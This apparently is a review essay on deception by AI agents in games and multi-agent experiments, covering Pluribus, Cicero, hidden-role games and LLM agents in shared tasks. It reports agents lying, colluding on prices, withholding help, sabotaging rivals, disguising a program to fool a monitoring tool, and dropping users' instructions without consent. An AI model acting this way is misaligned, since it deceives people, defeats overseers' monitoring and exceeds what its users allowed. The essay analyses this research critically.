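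Pluribus can bluff without a model of any particular opponent's mind. It tracks how likely it was to reach the current position with each possible hand, which is what an opponent who knew its strategy perfectly would infer about its cards. It does this in the same way for every opponent. Because it does not identify its opponents or adjust to their habits, it would go on bluffing against someone who called every bet.

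Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, where a big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand. Brown and Sandholm consider this a very high rate. They did not measure how much of it came from bluffing, although Facebook AI, which helped develop Pluribus, says success at poker requires bluffing.

In a second survey, *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count these bluffs as learned deception. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They also cite AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that sent troops to one place as a distraction while preparing to attack elsewhere. Both cases fit this definition, although players of these games expect such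 tricks.

### Traitors in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, such as Werewolf and Among Us, a few players who know everyone's role compete against a larger group who do not. According to *Hidden-Role Games* (2023), early work with deep reinforcement learning usually did not let the players communicate, so a traitor could mislead others only through its actions.

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, while one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general. A green soldier earns points only by cutting down trees. Red can see which team the other soldiers are on, but they cannot see red's team. Red scores 10 for killing the general, loses 10 if blue completes the rescue, and scores 5 if time runs out.

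In half of the training runs, red also received a bonus for misleading the others about its role. The bonus for an action is −log ρ, where

ρ = P(action if red) / P(action)

The denominator is the probability that an observer who does not know red's role would give to the action. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which the action changes the observer's belief that the soldier is red. Suppose blue thinks there is a 20% chance that the soldier is red. An action that red takes 60% of the time and the other roles take 10% of the time has an overall probability of 20%, so ρ is 3, blue's belief rises to 60%, and red loses about 1.1. An action that red takes 10% of the time and the others take 35% of the time has an overall probability of 30%, so ρ is one third, blue's belief falls to about 7%, and red gains about 1.1. The agent estimated ρ using a separate network that learned to predict what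 other players would expect the agent to do in each role. Aitchison and colleagues scaled the bonus to make up about a quarter of red's reward.

Blue soldiers gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.62 when red had trained with the bonus and 0.71 when it had not. Guessing from the number of players in each role would have given 0.66. The deceptive red players may therefore have left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Red's average score rose from −8.7 to −7.2. If no games timed out, red's win rate rose from about 6% to about 14%.

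Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, even though it was losing nearly every game and had an obvious reason to hide its role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful in this game than they had expected or too hard to discover. More surprisingly, the green soldier, which never received a bonus, gradually learned to hide its role. The researchers suspect that red had learned to pass for green, which made blue hostile to any soldier that appeared to be green. If so, green misled blue to protect itself.

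Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) did not reward deception in *Hidden Agenda*, a game in which four crewmates collect fuel for a ship and one impostor can freeze them with a short-range beam. From time to time, everyone votes on whom to lock up, and these votes are the only way to communicate. Each member of the winning side gets 4 points and each loser loses 4. The impostor also gets a point for every crewmate it freezes, and that crewmate loses a point. Crewmates get a quarter of a point for picking up fuel and another quarter for delivering it.

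With a standard learning algorithm, all ten training runs ended with the impostor winning mainly by freezing the crew. The researchers then also trained the agents to predict from their observations who the impostor was. With this added task, the impostor dominated in only five of ten runs. The crew won mainly by voting the impostor out in three runs and by collecting enough fuel in the other two.

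Some impostors learned to freeze only crewmates who were on their own, which conceals the impostor's role without sending a false signal. The only evidence of anything more deceptive is a single game that Kopparapu and colleagues describe. The impostor stayed close to a crewmate and fired its beam without hitting anyone, and the other players voted out the crewmate. That may have been a trick, or the players may have been confused about who had fired. An impostor has little need to deceive the crew when it can freeze them faster than they learn to identify it.

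In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used agents that could talk. These were small language models playing a version of Among Us, in which four crewmates complete tasks in different rooms and one imposter tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, everyone speaks twice and then votes on whom to eject. The models had learned English from ordinary text but saw no examples of people playing the game.

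Each crewmate learned to listen by predicting, after every message, who the imposter was. It learned to speak from a reward equal to the change in the group's total suspicion of the true imposter. For example, if three surviving crewmates gave the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, the total rose from 1.0 to 1.5 and the speaker received a reward of 0.5. The imposter's speaking reward was the negative of this change, so it was rewarded directly for misleading the crewmates.

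Without this training, the crew won less than 20% of games. With it, they won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on game outcomes and completed tasks. When crewmates and imposters trained against each other over several rounds, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%. Imposters copied the way crewmates talked and accused someone else when they came under suspicion, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Imposters without this training did the same to a lesser extent when they faced strong crewmates, probably by imitating messages from earlier in the discussion. Training therefore seems to have strengthened behavior the language model already showed.

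The crewmates also lied, although their reward less obviously encouraged it. They sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter because it persuaded the others to vote correctly. The reward for speaking depended only on how a message changed the listeners' suspicions, so an invented sighting of the guilty player could earn as much as a real one. These lies misled listeners about what the speaker had seen but helped the team identify the imposter. Agents can therefore learn to deceive even partners who share their goal if training rewards persuasion without checking whether messages are true. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game.

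Work on these games has continued with language models. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses an arena that records public and hidden information during play. It trains models with separate objectives for reading other players and influencing them.

### Asking for worthless books

Lying can help negotiators, although it is not necessary. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of agents divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging written messages. Each agent received its own values for the items but not its partner's. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each agent, and neither got any points if they failed to agree.

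The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its score against a fixed copy of the imitating network. In some versions, the agent also planned ahead by generating ten possible replies, simulating the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sending the reply with the highest average score. With both reinforcement learning and planning, the agent averaged 8.3 points to the imitating network's 4.2. Its lead over people was smaller, at 4.6 points to 4.2. Only 57% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the imitating network, because some people preferred no deal to giving in to such a stubborn partner.

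Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" in which an agent showed interest in an item that was worthless to it and later gave that item up as a concession. The researchers could recognise this because they knew every item's value to each side. In their example, the agent gets 5 points for each of two hats and nothing for the four books or the ball. It first offers the ball in exchange for the hats and books. When the human partner refuses, it asks for just the hats and offers the books and ball. The partner accepts, and the agent gets 10 points and the partner 6.

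This is weaker evidence than the paper's statement that its agents "learnt to deceive" suggests. The agent asked for the books, and a partner might infer from this that it valued them, but it never said so. People often open a negotiation by asking for more than they need. The human partner might also have accepted the second offer if it had come first. Lewis and colleagues do not report how often the tactic occurred or whether it raised scores. It would help to know whether the trained agents asked for worthless items more often than the imitating network did.

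The human dialogues could account for part of the behaviour. Participants were instructed to try hard to get as many points as they could, so some may well have used the same trick. Lewis and colleagues describe the participants as "generally honest" and therefore expected the imitating network to assign deceptive messages a low probability, but they don't report how many deceptive messages the data contained. The planning method could also choose only among replies generated by the network, which had learned its English from these people. Most plausibly, the agent learned the trick from human negotiators, and the reward made it use the trick more.

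The agents often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which may be a better example of a misleading signal. In the human data, "I agree" usually came near the end of a negotiation, and partners seldom bargained after it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the planning agents therefore expected these words to help get their offers accepted. Human partners found the habit frustrating, so it seems to have worked better on simulated partners than on real ones.

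### One selfish agent in a cooperative team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020), agents moved around a grid, saw only their surroundings and sent lists of numbers, rather than human language, to others within range. None of the tasks had a traitor's role. In one task, six agents had to visit every open cell in the grid, and in another, six agents had to visit every open cell in one half of it. In both, an agent scored only for cells that nobody had visited yet. In the third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

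The experiment had three stages:

1. A team learned to move and communicate so as to maximise its total reward.
2. The researchers replaced one member with an agent that learned from its own reward alone, while the rest of the team stopped learning.
3. The team resumed training in the presence of the selfish agent.

In the second stage, the researchers also trained a version of the selfish agent that could not send messages. The table lists the selfish agent's average score first, then a teammate's.

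| Task | Original team | Selfish agent is silent | Selfish agent sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all cells | 67.1 | 45.5 / 58.6 | 103.7 / 45.6 | 32.9 / 60.8 |
| Visit one half | 52.9 | 27.6 / 47.5 | 90.9 / 34.8 | 10.4 / 50.8 |
| Reach own goal | 29.1 | 17.8 / 28.0 | 37.7 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's score by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In the first task, it gained 58 points, roughly equal to its five teammates' combined loss. In the third, it gained about 20 points while its 15 teammates lost nearly 290. Its reward did not penalise harm to others, so training did not discourage this damage.

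To find out what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder to reconstruct the original team members' observations from their messages. When they applied it to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps of the area that agent had covered. A decoder trained on one sender can misread another that uses a different code, but the teammates had also learned to interpret the original team's messages, so the decoder probably shows roughly what they took the selfish agent to be reporting. Blumenkamp and Prorok also found that the selfish agent's messages distorted the teammates' internal estimates of which cells the group had covered, which is unusually direct evidence of something like a false belief.

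Once the team could learn again, its scores recovered to near their original level, and the selfish agent did worse than when it had been silent. This agrees with the theory that false signals benefit the sender as long as receivers do not adapt. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so their result does not show what would happen if the selfish agent could keep inventing new lies. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) tested a defence used after training, in which agents judge how much to trust their neighbours' messages by looking at those neighbours' past actions.

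The selfish agent was not directly rewarded for its messages, and being able to send them made no difference to performance when it worked in a separate area from its teammates. False messages were therefore useful because the agents competed over the same cells or routes. The researchers' training procedure also made false messages easy to learn. It calculated how each number in a message changed the teammates' probabilities of taking different actions, then adjusted the messages to encourage actions that had benefited the selfish agent. An agent that had to discover these effects by observing others would have a much harder task.

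### Cicero's promises

In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers just before the First World War and try to capture territory. They negotiate before each turn, but nothing forces them to keep their word. Meta's agent Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), scored more than twice the human average in an online league.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* includes Meta's description of how Cicero plans. Cicero predicts every player's moves from the conversation so far, as well as what the other players expect it to do. It then searches for moves that should bring a better result without straying far from those predictions. A language model writes messages to match the planned moves. Meta trained this model on a "truthful" subset of messages between human players. Mike Lewis, one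 of the developers, said Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally.

Park and colleagues went through the published game records and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". They give several examples:

- Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed this.
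- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The second example is consistent with Meta's position, because a promise can match Cicero's plan when it is made and Cicero can then find a better plan. Park and colleagues argue that this cannot explain the first example, because Cicero had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise to England. Their argument is strong, but Meta's claim is about the moves Cicero was planning when it wrote each message, and a game record does not show those plans. The remark about a girlfriend was plainly false, but it did not concern any planned move, so matching messages to moves could not have prevented it. The language model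 may have been imitating how people explain an absence.

In comments quoted by FinTech Weekly, a Meta spokesperson did not say whether Cicero lied, but said that it was purely a research project trained only to play Diplomacy and that the company had no plans to use the research.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, measured how often Cicero broke its promises. They ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and checked them against the players' final orders.

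| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments found | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did. But it sent about twice as many messages, so the totals per player and game were nearly the same, at about 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for people. Only about half of the cases the detection program flagged were real, and it missed betrayals of a general alliance because it looked only for specific moves. It would probably have missed some of the betrayals that Park and colleagues describe.

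The human players, however, thought Cicero lied more often than people did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies and 7.1% of each other's, though they were poor judges and correctly spotted only five lies by other people. They also lied more to Cicero, marking about 5% of their own messages to it as lies and 2% of those to one another. They knew a machine was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero.

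Deception does not seem to explain Cicero's success. It won 20 of the 24 games, but only 11% of its attempts to persuade people to adopt a move they had not planned succeeded, compared with 21% for people persuading other people. In games among seven copies of Cicero, being able to communicate about moves added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. The true effect of communication may have been zero. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

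Park and colleagues were right that Cicero broke promises despite Meta's efforts to make it honest, but "expert liar" overstates its skill at lying. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes a different approach, in which Diplomacy agents agree on joint plans through binding contracts, so an agent cannot break an agreement regardless of what it has learned about honesty.

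### Reward, opportunity and intention

The experiments support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' *AI Deception*, which concludes that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when circumstances trigger it. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent had no human lies to copy and no instruction to mislead, which shows that reward can be enough to produce functional deception when interests conflict and the receivers have stopped learning. But Aitchison and colleagues' red soldier had a similar conflict of interest and learned to deceive only when given a bonus. An incentive has little effect if the agent never comes across a deception that works, or if it finds an easier way to win.

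These agents may have misled others without intending to. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* distinguishes agents that learn to deceive by trial and error from agents that target the way others draw inferences, and places most reinforcement learning work in the first group. It treats Aitchison and colleagues' agents as an exception because they considered what others would infer about them. But the network that predicted those inferences served only to calculate the bonus during training. After training, red no longer needed the network and could follow habits that had misled blue without representing blue's beliefs.

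The negotiating agent comes closer to meeting Ward and colleagues' definition. It chose each message by simulating how its partner would respond, so if the simulated partner had reacted the same way to every offer, the agent would have had no reason to prefer one that included the books. It acted as though it knew the books were worthless, since it gave them away. But its simulations predicted the partner's words, not beliefs, and Lewis and colleagues did not check whether anyone came to believe that the agent wanted the books.

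A direct test would change the receiver and see whether the deception stops. Researchers could retrain Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent among teammates that ignore its messages, then decode what it sends. The pair's experiment with separate areas came close to this test, but it compared scores, which cannot show whether the messages had become true. For Cicero, researchers could compare each promise with the moves Cicero was planning when it made the promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded those plans, but used them to measure persuasion.

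## Language-model agents placed in games

Cicero learned from human games of Diplomacy before it played any. In many newer experiments, researchers describe a game to a general-purpose language model in a prompt and let it play without further training. Apart from in-context learning, the model's behaviour therefore reflects dispositions it acquired earlier. The points it wins are only numbers in the text, so it loses nothing outside the game by giving them away, and if it keeps as many as it can, it is following an instruction or one of those dispositions.

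An early example is GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Agents share a lake, and each decides how many tons of fish to catch every month. The fish grow back, but if the agents catch too many, the stock dies out permanently. In two other versions, the agents are shepherds or factory owners. Catching less is cooperative but not necessarily altruistic, because even a selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason to preserve the fish.

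*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that each game used five copies of one model, and that one suggested reason for overfishing was that the agents could not foresee its long-term effects. Some prompts therefore told them that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the fishing more sustainable, but it does not show why the agents had overfished, because the added sentence both gave them the result of a calculation and prompted them to think about what everyone should do.

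### Withholding help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to distinguish inability to cooperate from unwillingness. Ten copies of a model played colleagues in a company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of 100 pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public directory showed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy.

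The researchers told every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate. Each agent earned revenue only from its own tasks, so sending information did not change what it earned. Helping was therefore not altruism, which requires giving something up, and even a selfish agent had no direct reason to refuse.

Yadav and colleagues ran each of eight models five times and compared them with a simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted tasks immediately. The program completed 204 tasks, which they treated as the best possible result. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of that total, and o3-mini, a weaker model, reached 50%.

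To find out why, the researchers automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, the system sent all the necessary requests, and the agents decided whether to answer them. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A model that is able but unwilling to share information should do badly in the first version and well in the second. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes for mentions of withholding information or using it as leverage.

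| Model | Normal game | System makes requests | System answers requests | Notes that mention withholding or leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.1% |
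| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.3% |

By this test, o3 was able to do the work but unwilling to help. This is consistent with its notes, in one of which it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody had mentioned bargaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered requests but was poor at making them.

The test is less convincing for o3-mini. It hardly ever wrote about withholding, and it did three times worse when the system made the requests than when it had to make them itself. Unwillingness does not explain that drop. o3-mini still answered 77% of the automated requests, but a task needs four pieces, and at that rate all four arrive promptly only about a third of the time. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks it had everything for. Even o3 submitted only 43% of such tasks in this version,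 though it submitted all of them when the system answered the requests. The many incoming requests may have distracted the agents from their own work, which would look like unwillingness.

A bonus of a tenth of a task for each piece shared raised o3's average from 34 tasks to 100. But o3 also improved by 83% when the researchers merely explained that cooperating meant requesting what it needed, sending what others requested and submitting at once. This explanation should have made little difference if o3 had been deliberately withholding pieces, so part of the problem was probably how it interpreted the instruction to cooperate.

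Yadav and colleagues found no relation between a model's general ability and its performance in the game. They tested only eight models, all from 2025, so this is weak evidence about whether more capable models cooperate less.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the office game, all the agents had the same goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents' goals conflicted. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in a different programming language on a shared computer. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time, after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

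Agents built on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Without being asked to, they sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and some disguised their programs as harmless ones or as a rival's.

A run could end in three ways, unless the conflict simply went on:

- by force, when one agent locked the others out
- by passivity, when all but one agent gave up
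- by truce, when all of them agreed on a way to stop

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some of the Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first locked the others out and later reversed this.

The disguises were functional deception, and some of them came close to intentional deception as Ward and colleagues define it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that if its program looked like a rival's, the rival's software would wrongly identify it as one of the rival's own. The target was a monitoring program with no real beliefs, but the agent chose the disguise for its effect on that program.

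In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, apologised to each other and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. The agents had cooperated with each other, but hadn't asked their users to agree to a contest.

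### Price-fixing and simultaneous defection

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In this type of market, known as a Bertrand market, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

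A calculation like the earlier one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows when such an agreement can last. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of 1 per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves nothing for anyone. Keeping to the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − γ) and undercutting is worth 1, so the agreement is stable when

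γ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Collusion requires a γ, the weight sellers give to later rounds, of at least 2/3 with three sellers and at least 7/8 with eight. Selfish sellers that give later rounds enough weight therefore have a reason to collude at the buyers' expense.

The explicit agreements are clear evidence of collusion. Matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers would also end up with equal prices, though these would be closer to cost. Nobody told the agents to collude, but the instruction to maximise profit gave them a reason to, and people have written a great deal about price wars.

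In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic mentions this only briefly and attributes it to how similar the agents are. In another experiment, 18 of 30 copies of a model independently chose the same name for a piece of work. An agent that plans to defect while its partners cooperate is making a mistake if those partners are copies of it that decide to defect in the same round.

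Unlike the cloned robots that evolved honest signals, these agents gained nothing from helping their copies.

### Broken announcements

When an agent announces one move and makes another, it may have lied, or it may have changed its mind. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to tell these apart. Groups of five agents played six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent

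1. wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would say,
2. announced a move to the others,
3. chose its actual move after hearing all the announcements.

Shi and colleagues counted an announcement as broken if the agent's actual move differed from it, and the break as premeditated if the agent's private plan had also differed from the announcement. They neither asked the agents to lie nor forbade it. But they told the agents to maximise their own outcome, asked for the planned move and the planned announcement separately, and pointed out that the final choice was private. An agent could easily have taken these instructions as a hint to lie.

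The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five were copies of the same model, averaged over 20 runs of each game.

| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Diners split the bill equally, so ordering the expensive dish pays | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | The bar is fun only if fewer than half of them go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
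| Shared lake | Everyone gets nothing if the total catch is too large | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone has to give up $1, or everyone loses $5 | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Contributions help the group but cost the giver | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Rewards depend on the lowest effort in the group | 15% | 0% | 25% |

In the diner's dilemma, nearly all the broken announcements by GPT-5.2 and Llama were premeditated, but in the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were. Agents in the volunteer's dilemma mostly changed their moves after hearing the others, which makes sense if somebody else has already volunteered. A study that compared only announcements and moves would have counted both the premeditated breaks and these later changes as lies.

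Agents that made premeditated false announcements did not always gain from them, or even aim to exploit anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, and the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment but adds $6 to the bill. Ordering it therefore always gains the diner $3.80 and costs each of the others $1.20. Everyone ends up with $3 if all order the cheap dish, but only $2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2 each, as they would have without any announcements. They rated each other's trustworthiness at 1.2 out of 5 on average, so they probably fooled nobody. The Llama agents did the reverse, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned $2.99 each. The agents who heard these false announcements paid less than they would have if the announcements had been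 true.

Llama's behaviour in the El Farol bar game is even harder to explain as strategy. The agents nearly always announced that they would go and then stayed at home, so they earned almost nothing. Announcing a visit could keep others away, but an agent benefits only if it then goes.

Lying seemed to pay more when Shi and colleagues put different models in the same game. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82, while they earned $2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02, while they earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues say this is because Llama treats announcements as commitments, whereas the other two models treat them as cheap talk.

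However, Llama also ordered the cheap dish when it played with copies of itself, which were announcing the expensive one. It may have lost money because it tends to order the cheap dish, not because other agents deceived it. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the gap reversed, with Llama earning $4.38 and GPT-5.2 earning $1.53. These results show that earnings depend on the mix of models, but not that lies caused the losses.

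Some agents became more honest over time without becoming more generous. In the diner's dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. It still ordered the expensive dish, but now announced that it would. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 97% of its announcements to breaking 5%, while its contributions fell to almost nothing.

### Threats that agents did not carry out

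In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of GPT-5-mini manage industry and armies for up to 40 turns while using up a shared natural resource. Each agent could attack its neighbours in a network and declare whom it would attack on the next turn. The researchers judged lies only by comparing the agents' declarations with their actions. They also misled the agents by telling them that they could restore the shared resource, which the rules made impossible.

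Bhandary and colleagues found that 44% of declarations did not match what the agent did next when the prompt did not mention lying, compared with 65% when it said that lying was allowed. They conclude that deception emerges without permission.

The 44% figure probably overstates how often the agents lied, because it counts every change of mind as a lie. An agent may declare a plan honestly, then change it before the next turn because its target has built up its army or a weaker neighbour has appeared. The increase to 65% is better evidence of lying, since agents could change their minds in both conditions, but it came after the researchers had suggested lying.

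When agents' actions didn't match their declarations, most were bluffing, by threatening an attack and doing nothing, or creating a diversion, by threatening one agent and attacking another. Giving agents permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that fear of retaliation might explain why this was rare.

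When lying was allowed, the average survival rate rose from 26% to 40% among agents with no record of their neighbours' honesty, and from 32% to 47% among agents with one. These figures compare whole populations, so they do not show whether the agents that lied outlived the honest ones.

### Agents with a deceptive role

In the remaining two studies, some agents had roles that gave them a reason to deceive. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 games of Among Us played by four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. The prompt did not dictate any lies, but the impostor's role almost required some deception.

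A second language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of deceptive remarks as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, while the two human coders agreed with each other on 73%. This shows that Gemini recognises vagueness about as well as people do, but not that the vagueness was deceptive, since an innocent player who saw nothing would also be vague.

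Players equivocated more often in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players may have equivocated more only because they talked more. No type of deception reliably predicted who won.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared three personas assigned to agents running Gemma 3, a small model from Google. The neutral agent had no aim beyond its own payoff. The benevolent agent cared equally about its partner's payoff and did not wish to deceive. The deceptive agent cared more about its own payoff and was allowed to mislead its partner if that served its interest.

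Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds, with the standard payoffs given earlier. One move in ten flipped at random, so agents could not always tell a betrayal from an accident. An agent counted as lying if it promised to cooperate and then chose to defect, or if it called a deliberate defection an accident. The deceptive persona broke 84% of its promises to cooperate. The neutral persona lied 1.1% of the time, and the benevolent persona never lied.

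In this game, the deceptive persona earned 1.69 points per round against a neutral partner, while a neutral or benevolent agent earned about 2.3. Partners stopped cooperating with the deceiver. Communication helped honest agents because they could explain accidental defections and return to cooperation. After both players had defected, a neutral agent went back to cooperating 22% of the time if it could send messages and 9% if it could not.

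The same persona did very well in a four-player version of Cleanup, where each agent chose in every round between harvesting apples and cleaning.

| One deceptive agent with | Messages | Its score per round | Each partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Three benevolent agents | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Three neutral agents | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

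The deceptive agent promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. Its partners cleaned more when messages were possible. They could not punish only the deceptive agent, because they would have lost their own apples too if they had stopped cleaning. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent could stop cooperating with just the partner that had lied.

Whether lying works also depends on how well the listeners detect it. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

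### Familiar stories and textbook games

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, drawing on the many character types and plots in its training text. If a conversation resembles a love triangle, the model may continue it as the rejected lover. On this view, an agent that schemes against its rivals could be continuing a familiar story, so we should not infer from its scheming that it is jealous or ambitious.

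*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) provides some direct evidence that language models borrow from their training data. An influence function estimates how much a passage in that data contributed to an answer. The study examined answers in which an early AI assistant spoke like a hostile machine. In two examples, the most influential passages for the largest model were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI.

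In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many researchers took such combinations as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the right signs. Nim may have learned only that making lots of signs brought food or tickles.

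Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions and rule out less exciting explanations. They also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do without being asked). Experiments that make an agent an impostor in Among Us or give it a deceptive persona mainly demonstrate capability. The other experiments provide more evidence about propensity, but only to the extent that their prompts did not suggest the behaviour.

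Assigned roles do not explain all of the deception and sabotage. In the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the persona accounts for almost all of the lying in the prisoner's dilemma. But GPT-5.2 acted against nearly all its announcements in the diner's dilemma without a persona, and Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other while working as ordinary programmers.

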